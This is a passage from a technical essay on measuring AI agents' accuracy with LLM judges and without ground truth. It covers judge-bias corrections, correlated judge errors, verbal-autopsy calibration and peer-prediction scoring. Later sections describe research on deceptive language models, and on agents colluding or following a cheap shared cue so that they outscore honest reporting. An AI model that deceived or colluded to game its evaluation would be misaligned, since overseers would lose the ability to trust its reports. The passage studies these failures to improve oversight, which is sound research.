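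In general, let *s* and *a* again be the judge's pass rates for right and wrong verdicts in the labelled cases, and let *s*′ and *a*′ be the same rates for the new agent. The judge passes θ*s*′ + (1 − θ)*a*′ of the agent's verdicts. Putting this into the correction and subtracting θ gives the bias:

[θ(*s*′ − *s*) + (1 − θ)(*a*′ − *a*)] / (*s* − *a*).

In the example, this is 0.714 × (0.6 − 0.9)/0.7, or −31 percentage points. Grading more verdicts does not reduce it. It can also reverse a ranking, since an agent with short traces and only 60 percent accuracy would now rank higher.

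*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, by Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, derives this formula and cites evidence of the problem. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' traces with expert labels, three LLM judges passed 84 to 88 percent of successful runs among the shortest third of traces, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest. Long runs differ from short ones in other ways, so length may not be the cause. When the correction for each agent used error rates from the other agents, the results were off by −19 to +10 points.

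Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote can make the results worse. If a judge passes 90 percent of correct verdicts with short traces and 40 percent of those with long traces, a majority vote over three independent calls passes 97 percent of the short-trace verdicts and 35 percent of the long-trace ones.

### The four-agent benchmark

Ameur and colleagues compared several remedies by running a partly simulated benchmark with four agents 250 times. The simplest method applied one correction to every agent. It used the judge's exact average error rates in the labelled cases, so all of its bias came from applying those rates to other agents.

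| Method | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One correction for every agent | 16.8 points | 1.6% |
| True error rates for each kind of trace | 1.8 points | 93.9% |
| Random audit with equal chances | 2.3 points | 93.9% |
| Random audit, more checks where the outcome was less certain | 2.1 points | 95.0% |

The single correction had a bias of 24.5 points for the worst-affected agent and never put all four agents in the right order. Both audits, which used the augmented estimator, kept the bias below 0.3 points for every agent.

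The second method did well because it had the judge's true error rates for each kind of trace, but estimating those rates takes many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted traces into 48 kinds by length, task and tool use. With 600 labels, only 21 percent of an agent's traces belonged to kinds with at least five right and five wrong examples, and the corrected accuracy was off by 18.8 points on average. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12 percent of the agent's own runs kept the error at about 2 points.

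The 24.5-point bias depends on how strongly the simulation tied the judge's mistakes to the kind of trace, so it shows how large the error from a single correction can be but not its typical size. The real traces in AgentRewardBench suggest that errors nearly that large do occur.

### Three judges and no right answers

A latent class model estimates the judges' error rates and the agent's accuracy together, using only the judges' answers. The best-known version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess about which verdicts are right. It estimates each judge's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

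The method assumes conditional independence, which means that one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely, either among right verdicts or among wrong ones. If this holds, the judges tend to agree only because each is responding to the truth.

Suppose three judges grade 1,000 verdicts. All three pass 596 of them, exactly two pass 252, exactly one passes 108 and none passes 44. Each judge passes 80 percent, and each pair of judges agrees in passing 68 percent. If the judges graded independently, both members of a pair would pass 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. The difference, 0.04, is the covariance between the two judges' grades.

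Let *J*₁, *J*₂ and *J*₃ be the gaps between the judges' pass rates for right and wrong verdicts. On right verdicts, judge 1's pass rate is above its overall average by (1 − θ)*J*₁, and on wrong ones it is below by θ*J*₁. Multiplying these differences for two judges and averaging over right and wrong verdicts gives

*c*₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)*J*₁*J*₂,

and similarly for the other pairs. Doing the same for all three judges gives

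*T* = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)*J*₁*J*₂*J*₃.

The unknown gaps cancel when *T*² is divided by the product of the three covariances:

*T*²/(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)] − 4.

In the example, *T* is −0.012 and the ratio is 2.25, so θ(1 − θ) is 1/6.25, or 0.16. The agent's accuracy is therefore 80 or 20 percent. If the judges are better than chance, a negative *T* means that most verdicts are right, so the accuracy is 80 percent. Each covariance is then 0.16 × *J*², which makes each gap *J* 0.5. Each judge passes 80 percent of verdicts overall, so it must pass 90 percent of right verdicts and 40 percent of wrong ones. A majority vote would have passed 84.8 percent of the verdicts, which overstates the agent's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points.

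Two judges provide only two pass rates and one covariance, but there are five unknowns: the accuracy and each judge's two error rates. If two judges each pass 80 percent of verdicts and both pass 68 percent, the accuracy could be 80 percent as before. It could also be 50 percent if each judge passes every right verdict and 60 percent of wrong ones.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges can be enough if they grade two groups of cases with different shares of right verdicts. The grades then give six independent frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns, provided each judge has the same error rates in both groups. Easy and hard outages are natural groups, but a judge that is less accurate on long traces probably has different error rates in the two groups.

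Ranking agents requires less than estimating their accuracy. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves that with unlimited data, one pass-or-fail judge ranks agents correctly if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every agent, whatever those rates are. Under these conditions, the more accurate agent gets the higher pass rate. If the judge uses three or more grades, the ranking can be wrong even when these conditions hold.

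### Shared mistakes look like accuracy

Judges built on the same language model may make the same mistakes. Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 verdicts are right and that each judge passes 90 percent of the right ones. Of the 200 wrong verdicts, 100 are so plausible that each judge also passes 90 percent of them, while each judge passes only 20 percent of the other 100.

| | True value | Latent class estimate |
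|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Share of wrong verdicts each judge passes | 55% | 20% |

The model counts the plausible mistakes as correct verdicts because the judges treat both the same way. It fits the data perfectly, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem, and neither would adding judges with the same blind spot. In the extreme case, three copies of one judge always give the same answer, and the model estimates that each is 100% accurate.

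In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested the effect of asking one model repeatedly. Seven models each rated 250 answers ten times for whether they matched a reference. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model's ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the standard statistical model's 95 percent interval for the share of wrong answers accepted missed the value computed from human labels, and its estimate of the total error rate was too low.

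Adding a parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item raised the model's coverage to 90 percent on the balanced set, but the corrected model generally requires at least five ratings per item instead of three. It also assumes that pass rates vary between items according to a particular distribution, so it could still fail if a judge reliably passes one kind of wrong verdict.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

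Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

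Some of the answers counted as shared errors may be right. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct, and a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most. But grouping items by how much people disagreed explained only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall on the main dataset.

More accurate judges can be even less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9, and adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. However, the most independent panel is not always the most accurate. A majority vote of the first three was right 93.3 percent of the time,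 compared with 91.5 percent for all eleven.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues confirm only the first finding. Their average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

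Evaluators can relax the independence assumption by requiring it to hold only among cases with the same recorded features, such as trace length. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proves that three judges are still enough under this weaker assumption. The change helps only if the recorded features capture why judges fail on the same cases. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult weaker models found each item, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

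Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, is more optimistic about combining judges without labels. Ahn's method gives more weight to judges whose scores track a common underlying quality, and the weights matched how well each judge agreed with people. On a set of news summaries, the combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.556 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. This is compatible with Kohli's result because Ahn measured whether the scores put items in the right order. If every judge overrates the agent by the same amount, the order doesn't change, but the estimated accuracy is too high.

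Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that with labelled cases to learn from, keeping weak judges usually gave better probabilities than using only the most accurate ones. A judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, once the evaluator knows to reverse its answers.

### Ranges that do not need independence

Without an assumption about how judges' errors are related, their answers alone give no information about the agent's accuracy, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. The judges might give the same mix of answers to right and wrong verdicts, and then any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent fits the data. Assuming that right verdicts pass at least as often as wrong ones does not help, because the two rates could still be equal.

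Limits on a judge's error rates narrow the possible range of the agent's accuracy. Suppose a judge passes 70 percent of the agent's verdicts, and labelled cases show that it passes at least 85 percent of right verdicts (its sensitivity) and rejects at least 75 percent of wrong ones (its specificity). The agent's accuracy is highest if the judge passes 85 percent of right verdicts and no wrong ones, which gives 0.70/0.85, or 82 percent. It is lowest if the judge passes every right verdict and a quarter of the wrong ones, which gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60 percent. With several judges, the accuracy must lie where their ranges overlap, even if their errors are correlated. The evaluator should record each judge's answers separately. In an application to toxic comments, doing so roughly halved the width of the range compared with recording only the number of votes.

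Ameur and colleagues recommend giving a range for the agent's success rate when the labelled cases omit some kinds of trace. In their example, the omitted kinds make up 20 percent of the agent's runs, and successes among the other runs make up 44.5 percent of all runs. The success rate is therefore between 44.5 percent, if every run of the omitted kinds failed, and 64.5 percent, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5 percent. Applying the error rates from short traces to all runs gave 43.1 percent, which is outside the range.

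Ameur and colleagues also give a range of possible accuracies for cases where the judges' errors may be related. The evaluator sets a limit on how far the covariances could be from their values under independence, then reports every accuracy compatible with that limit. In a simulated case, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2 percent when the true accuracy was 52.5 percent. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range from 41.3 to 59.7 percent. The evaluator cannot work out the limit from the judges' answers, so it has to come from human labels or another outside source. Without a limit, Ameur and colleagues advise showing how the estimate changes with the assumed dependence and not ranking the agents. With one, an agent should rank above another only if its whole range is above the other's.

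When judges err independently, estimating accuracy from their judgments without labels can work about as well as an audit. In the simulations with independent errors, the average error of the estimate was 0.9 points without labels, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 points for a random audit of 10 percent of cases. When the judges' errors had the strongest dependence tested, the average error without labels rose to 3.4 points, while the audit's stayed the same.

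Even without labels, disagreement between judges also limits how accurate they can be. If two judges disagree on 30 percent of verdicts, at least one of them is wrong each time, so they cannot both be more than 85 percent accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses logical checks of this kind, which hold even if the judges' errors are correlated. These checks can show that at least one judge is inaccurate, but they cannot confirm that judges who agree are accurate.

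### Verbal autopsy

Public health researchers have long had to estimate the number of deaths from each cause using unreliable judgments about individual deaths. In countries where few deaths get a medical diagnosis, they use verbal autopsy, in which interviewers ask relatives about the illness and an algorithm assigns a cause. The algorithms often disagree. For the same 1,841 child deaths in Mozambique, one algorithm attributed 19.4 percent to malaria and another 7.8 percent, according to *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*.

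The CHAMPS research network provides a better reference standard for a small number of deaths. Its staff take tissue samples soon after a child dies, and a panel of experts uses these samples, laboratory tests and medical records to determine the cause. Comparing the panel's causes with the algorithm's gives a misclassification matrix, which shows how often the algorithm assigns each cause to deaths that were really due to another.

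With that matrix, researchers can extend the Rogan-Gladen correction to many causes. Let *pᵢ* be the true share of deaths from cause *i*, and let φ*ᵢⱼ* be the chance that the algorithm assigns cause *j* to such a death. The share of deaths that the algorithm assigns to *j* is

*qⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* φ*ᵢⱼpᵢ*.

Each cause of death has one equation, and solving the equations together gives the true share of deaths from each cause. Suppose an algorithm recognizes 40 percent of newborn deaths from infection and 90 percent of those from premature birth, and confuses each cause only with the other.

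| | Algorithm assigned infection | Algorithm assigned prematurity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of infection | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Died of prematurity | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Researchers see only the bottom row. The correction gives (0.31 − 0.1)/(0.4 − 0.1), or 70 percent infection, which is the correct share. It would fail if the algorithm assigned causes in the same proportions to both kinds of death, because the denominator would be zero.

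In practice, corrections can be nearly as large. In *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026) combined three algorithms to estimate the causes of 1,192 newborn deaths in Mozambique.

| Cause | Before correction | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, meningitis and other infections | 26% | 58% | 47–68% |
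| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6–18% |
| Complications during birth | 25% | 13% | 6–22% |

### Error rates that vary by country

The algorithms' error rates differ between countries, much as a judge's error rates differ between agents. One algorithm, EAVA, identified 31 percent of newborn deaths from infection in Kenya but only 6 percent in South Africa. EAVA checks causes in a fixed order, with sepsis near the end. Of 61 newborns who had died of infection, 37 met its criteria for sepsis, but it assigned sepsis to only two because the other 35 also met the criteria for an earlier cause. The interviews also differ between countries. To detect suffocation at birth, EAVA needs an answer to the question about how soon the baby cried, which was missing for 11 of 17 relevant deaths in South Africa and 7 of 20 in Kenya.

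Correcting an algorithm's results with another country's error rates can produce impossible estimates. Suppose the algorithm in the earlier example recognizes 55 percent of infection deaths in a second country with the same true causes of death. It assigns 415 of 1,000 deaths to infection, and correcting that count with the first country's matrix gives an infection share of 105 percent. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) presents software that moves the matrix toward that of a perfect algorithm until every share is possible, but this doesn't supply the right error rates for the second country.

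Estimating a separate matrix for each country is difficult because CHAMPS has examined so few deaths. In *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023) report that an earlier set of 570 newborn deaths from six countries had no deaths in 32 percent of the combinations of country, true cause and assigned cause. They therefore start from a simpler model, in which the algorithm either identifies the true cause or assigns a cause with probabilities that don't depend on the true one. With six causes, this model needs 11 parameters instead of 30. The full model departs from this pattern, and from the average of all countries, only as far as a country's data justify.

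For newborns, the country-specific estimates were 34 to 38 percent closer to the observed error rates than estimates from a single matrix for all countries. Part of that improvement is automatic, because a more flexible model fits its own data better. Nobody can check the correction on deaths with only an interview, which are the ones that matter most. CHAMPS examined deaths in hospitals, while the Mozambican survey covered whole communities, where relatives may describe illnesses differently.

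In one example from *VA-Calibration*, doctors in India assigned causes of death from interviews. No matrix existed for doctors, so the researchers used the one for EAVA, which works in a similar way. This reduced the estimated number of pneumonia deaths from 38 to 16. The accuracy of that correction depends on how closely the doctors' mistakes resemble EAVA's.

The reference standard also contains errors. *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* reports that causes of death based on tissue sampling match those from full autopsies about 75 percent of the time. The corrected totals therefore estimate what the CHAMPS panel would have found, which may differ from the true causes.

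### Right totals from wrong verdicts

Correcting the total does not correct the verdict on any particular death. In the example with 1,000 newborns, the correction raises the estimate of infection deaths from 310 to 700, but it doesn't show which 420 of the 690 "prematurity" deaths were really infections. The algorithm is still right about only 550 of the 1,000 deaths.

According to the matrix, a death that the algorithm attributes to prematurity has a 61 percent chance of being due to infection. With only the algorithm's answers to go on, the best guess for each death would be infection. That would be right for 700 deaths instead of 550, but it would put the infection total at 1,000 when the true total is 700, so the best guesses for individual deaths do not give the best estimate of the total.

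Likewise, Zhang and Martinez found that when an LLM judge passed right and wrong answers at similar rates, adding human labels for some items improved the estimate of the share of right answers but not the classification of individual items. A company could similarly use corrected totals to learn whether databases or networks cause more of its outages, which is enough to decide where to spend money, but an engineer who wants to know what caused last night's outage would need more evidence about that outage.

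## Scoring verdicts against other verdicts

Some verdicts can never be checked against outside evidence, because the logs have expired and no audit or follow-up is possible. An evaluator can still ask a second agent about the same outage and compare the answers. Latent class models use such comparisons to estimate judges' error rates. Another family of methods uses them to score each report, aiming to ensure that an agent scores best by investigating properly and reporting what it found.

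Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews over 25 of these methods and finds the evidence that they work "sparse and weak". Most are so complicated that the people being scored cannot see how their answers affect their rewards. Lehmann also advises against using them when anyone can check the truth, even occasionally. If engineers audit a random 5 percent of verdicts and score those with a proper scoring rule, the agent's expected score is 5 percent of what it would be under a full audit, so the same report still maximizes it.

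### Two agents and one outage

The simplest method rewards two reporters when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two strangers label the same picture. Lehmann uses a picture of an Iberian lynx to illustrate the method's weakness. A player who recognizes the species still does better to type "lynx", because the partner will probably type that.

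Rewarding agreement can also encourage agents to misreport the cause of an outage. Suppose recent changes cause 200 of 1,000 outages, and two agents investigate each outage separately. Each finds signs of a bad change in 120 of the 200 outages that a change caused, and in 40 of the other 800. An agent that finds such signs is right in 120 of 160 cases, so it should be 75 percent confident that a change caused the outage. But the other agent finds signs in only 74 of those 160 outages (72 real cases and 2 shared false alarms), or 46 percent. If the evaluator rewards matching answers, an agent that finds signs of a bad change therefore does better by reporting "something else".

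Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, removes this incentive by treating each agent's report as a forecast of the other agent's report. If the first agent reports "change", the evaluator enters a 46 percent forecast that the second agent will too. If the first reports "something else", the forecast is 10 percent, because the second agent finds signs of a change in 86 of the remaining 840 outages. The evaluator then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the second agent's report. The table gives the first agent's expected Brier loss if the second is honest.

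| What the first agent found | It reports "change" | It reports "something else" |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a bad change | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| No such signs | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Honesty has the lower loss in both rows, but only because the second agent is honest. If the second agent always reports "something else", the first does best by always reporting it as well, for a loss of 0.01 per outage. Two honest agents lose 0.12 on average. Game theorists call both patterns equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its behavior alone, and here the agents do much better in the one that tells the evaluator nothing. (Always reporting "change" is also an equilibrium, with a loss of 0.29.)

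In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy that uses many cases. The evaluator takes the rate at which two agents agree about the same outage and subtracts the rate at which their answers would match if they were about different outages. This difference is the numerator of kappa. The honest agents agree on 82.8 percent of outages and would match by chance on 73.1 percent, so they score 9.7 points. Agents that always report "something else" match 100 percent of the time whether or not the outages are the same, so they score zero. The evaluator also no longer needs to know the 46 and 10 percent in advance.

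### Surrogate scoring rules

Even if everyone is honest, a peer prediction score is hard to interpret because it depends on the other agent's mistakes as well as one's own. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, construct a score that equals the true Brier loss on average if the evaluator has a noisy stand-in for the truth and knows how often it is wrong.

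Suppose an agent gives a 70 percent chance that a change caused an outage. Its Brier loss is 0.09 if a change did cause it and 0.49 if not. Nobody will ever know which, but a second agent flags outages that it attributes to a change. It misses 20 percent of the true cases and falsely flags 10 percent of the others. Let *a* be the loss that the evaluator assigns when the second agent flags the outage, and *b* the loss when it does not. For the average to be correct whatever the truth is, these must satisfy

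0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.09 if a change was the cause;

0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 0.49 if it was not.

The solution is *a* = −0.024 and *b* = 0.547. In general, let *e*₁ be the share of true cases that the stand-in misses and *e*₀ the share of other cases that it falsely flags. If *L*₁ and *L*₀ are the losses the forecast would get if the answer were yes or no, then

*a* = [(1 − *e*₀)*L*₁ − *e*₁*L*₀] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

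*b* = [(1 − *e*₁)*L*₀ − *e*₀*L*₁] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

The negative loss offsets the times when the stand-in misses a true case and the agent's loss is 0.547 instead of 0.09. The correction also encourages honest reporting. An agent that believes there is a 70 percent chance that a case is true expects a flag with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59 percent. It would do best by reporting 59 percent if the evaluator treated flags as the truth, but with the surrogate score it does best by reporting 70 percent.

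The formulas make the scores noisier because they divide by the same kind of gap as the Rogan-Gladen correction. With a stand-in that errs 40 percent of the time in each direction, the same forecast would score either −0.71 or 1.29. The average would still be right, but the evaluator would need many more verdicts to estimate it.

A more serious problem arises if the second agent tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first agent is 90 percent confident that a change was to blame, and it is wrong. Its true loss is 0.81, and with a false-flag rate of 10 percent, the surrogate score also averages 0.81. But if the first agent's wrong explanation is plausible enough to mislead the second 60 percent of the time, the surrogate score averages only 0.24, so the method under-penalizes the confident mistakes that matter most.

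An evaluator could measure the stand-in's error rates on cases with known answers, if it errs equally often on cases without them. Liu and Chen instead estimate the rates from how often one, two and three agents give the same answer. Their method requires much the same assumptions as a latent class model, including that agents err independently and have the same error rates on every case. The evaluator must also know which of the two answers is more often true, because honest reports about one set of cases can look exactly like reversed reports about another. If all the agents always give the same answer, the estimated values of *e*₀ and *e*₁ add up to 1, and the evaluator pays nobody.

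In *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), participants forecast whether findings from a pool of 3,000 social science papers would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. The program planned only about 250 replications, and the team used surrogate scores to pick monthly prize winners long before any results arrived. Forecasts combined using these scores correlated strongly with prices in a betting market on the same claims. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the forecasters and traders came from the same community and could share a mistake.

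The betting market instead paid out only on claims that someone replicated. It scaled the payments by inverse-probability weighting, which gives traders a reason to take every claim seriously without peer scoring.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that is simpler to explain. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other team to be careful and accurate should give their own best estimate of the truth.

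Forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all answer zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that hard work leads everyone to the same number. A forecaster with private information might also leave it out of their forecast, fearing that the other team lacks it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of the other team's 50 members independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent.

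In the first of their two studies, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, whose values would be known within a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group got no reward for accuracy. The other two competed for prizes, one based on what happened and the other based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. The table gives the median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

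| Group | Middle estimates | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the outcome for the middle estimates and slightly less well for the full range. But the participants were predicting a panel with an excellent record, not one another, and the researchers rewarded the panel's members for matching the real outcomes. The study therefore shows that people make an effort when they have to match experts who are themselves rewarded for accuracy, but it does not show what happens when two groups are scored only against each other.

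In the second study, estimates from two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters were compared only with each other. In August 2020 the teams estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 that year.

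Nobody can check those estimates directly, but the forecasters also predicted how many people would die without any new policy. Their median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. Two teams can therefore agree closely while their forecasts are far off. Both teams had drawn on the same published models and news stories, which may explain both the agreement and the error.

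The first study's approach suits outages better. A company could choose engineers who had accurately diagnosed outages with confirmed causes, then reward an agent for predicting their median verdict on the unconfirmed ones. The score would be only as reliable as the engineers' judgment on the unconfirmed outages, which are probably harder to diagnose.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later reporter who knows more as the stand-in for the truth. Reporters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds their own evidence and gives a new probability. After each report there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few reporters get a flat fee, and the others get a payment that depends on whether they moved the forecast toward the final one. If a reporter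 changes the forecast from *q*′ to *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)].

A reporter who raises the forecast chance of a bad release from 50 to 80 percent scores 0.33 if the final forecast is 90 percent and -0.50 if it is 30 percent. If nobody changes the forecast, everyone scores zero, so reporters gain nothing by all saying the same thing.

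The danger is that reporters can influence the final forecast, because the last reporter reads their reports. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this influence shrinks as more evidence arrives, and that honesty is an equilibrium when there are enough later reporters. Suppose each reporter finds a clue that appears in 80 percent of outages caused by a release and 20 percent of other outages. By their formula, 21 later reporters are then enough to guarantee that an honest reporter's belief is within one percentage point of the final forecast they should expect. If the clue appears in 60 and 40 percent, the formula requires 149. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula gives an upper limit on the influence.

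The proof assumes that all reporters start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and have evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. Twenty-one copies of a model reading the same log would not have such independent evidence. The idea is more promising when later reporters have new information. The second look at Mendral's failed jobs found that the import warnings also appeared in the jobs that passed, so the second look was a reasonable standard for judging the original verdict. But once the logs have expired, a later reporter may know less than the first.

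### A cheap shared cue

The main objection to scoring reports against other reports is that reporters can coordinate on something easier to observe than the truth. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays. Judging an essay's argument takes effort, while its length and spelling mistakes are visible at a glance. If all the students grade by length, they will agree almost perfectly.

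Subtracting chance agreement does not prevent this. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 outages happened within an hour after a release, and both agents blame a change for exactly those outages. They agree every time and would match by chance on 58 percent of outages, so they score 42 points, compared with 9.7 for the honest agents.

Gao and colleagues prove that the problem affects any method that uses only the reports and works without knowing in advance how they should be distributed. Such a method cannot distinguish careful reports from reports of an easily observed cue that happens to have the same statistical pattern. It must reward both equally, even though careful reporters also spend effort investigating. So there are always situations in which everyone would be better off following the cue.

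Limited access to the truth solves this, and Gao and colleagues show that it can work better without peer prediction. Suppose a careful investigation costs an agent one point of effort, and when engineers check a case, it earns ten points more than following the cue. If the agent gets a fixed payment for unchecked cases, investigating is worthwhile whenever engineers check more than 10 percent of cases. Now suppose the evaluator uses peer prediction for the unchecked cases. While the others follow the cue, an agent that investigates also loses, say, four points on each unchecked case because its reports no longer match theirs. If engineers check a share *p* of cases, investigating is worthwhile only if

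10*p* > 1 + 4(1 − *p*),

so they must check more than 36 percent. The evaluator could settle for making honesty the better outcome for the group as a whole. If following the cue together earns two points more per unchecked case than honesty does, that still requires checking 25 percent.

The theorem requires that agents can coordinate on the cue and that doing so pays at least as well as honesty when investigating is free. The existing methods that Gao and colleagues examined meet these conditions when a suitable cue is available, though some do so only with certain scoring rules. The theorem also compares only what the methods guarantee, and people may report honestly even if a more profitable equilibrium exists. Some experiments found honest reporting, but in one the participants colluded on uninformative answers. An evaluator who can check one case in ten has little reason to risk dishonest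 reporting.

Spot checks can improve even the verdicts that nobody will be able to check. If the agent cannot tell in advance which logs will survive, it has the same reason to investigate every outage properly. The checks still don't show whether a particular unchecked verdict was right.

### Peer prediction for language models

Language models can follow a shared cue without coordinating. For example, models that learned from the same public postmortems may all tend to blame the latest release. Training on a peer prediction reward would then strengthen this tendency, since training favors whatever answers score well. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors have an average correlation of about 0.4, which suggests that such shared tendencies are common.

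Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, published in January, tried peer prediction on models with up to 405 billion parameters. Several models answer a question, and a separate, often much smaller model called the expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

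If reading the second answer raises the estimated probability from 2 to 10 percent, the score is ln 5, or 1.61. An answer that helps the expert predict many other answers gets a high total.

The researchers used about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, without giving it the correct answers. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training with an ordinary LLM judge with 7 billion parameters.

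Peer prediction worked even when the models being evaluated were over 100 times larger than the experts, while ordinary judges did worse than guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

The detailed results are more mixed. When the researchers compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the models. The 81 percent came from an expert almost five times larger than the models it was scoring, which does not fit the explanation. Scores were also only weakly related to whether individual answers were correct. The correlation was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion,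 while an ordinary judge with 7 billion reached 0.24. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Diagnosing an outage requires both reasoning and knowledge of particular systems, so it is hard to guess how well scores would track accuracy there.

Qiu and colleagues answer part of the coordination objection. They prove that honest reporting gives every participant the highest expected reward of any equilibrium, but in their model each participant has only one private answer to report or distort. Gao and colleagues base their argument on the observation that reporters usually have a second signal that takes less effort to get. In one test with four participants, deception scored higher than honesty once two or more of them were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honesty usually still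 scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers call collusion an open problem.

These experiments also concern models that give answers they have reason to think false, rather than models that share an honest mistake. If three agents all wrongly conclude that the 1:40 release caused the outage, each is reporting honestly when it blames the release, and each report helps predict the others. Peer prediction is designed to reward such reports.

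### Probabilities that do not add up

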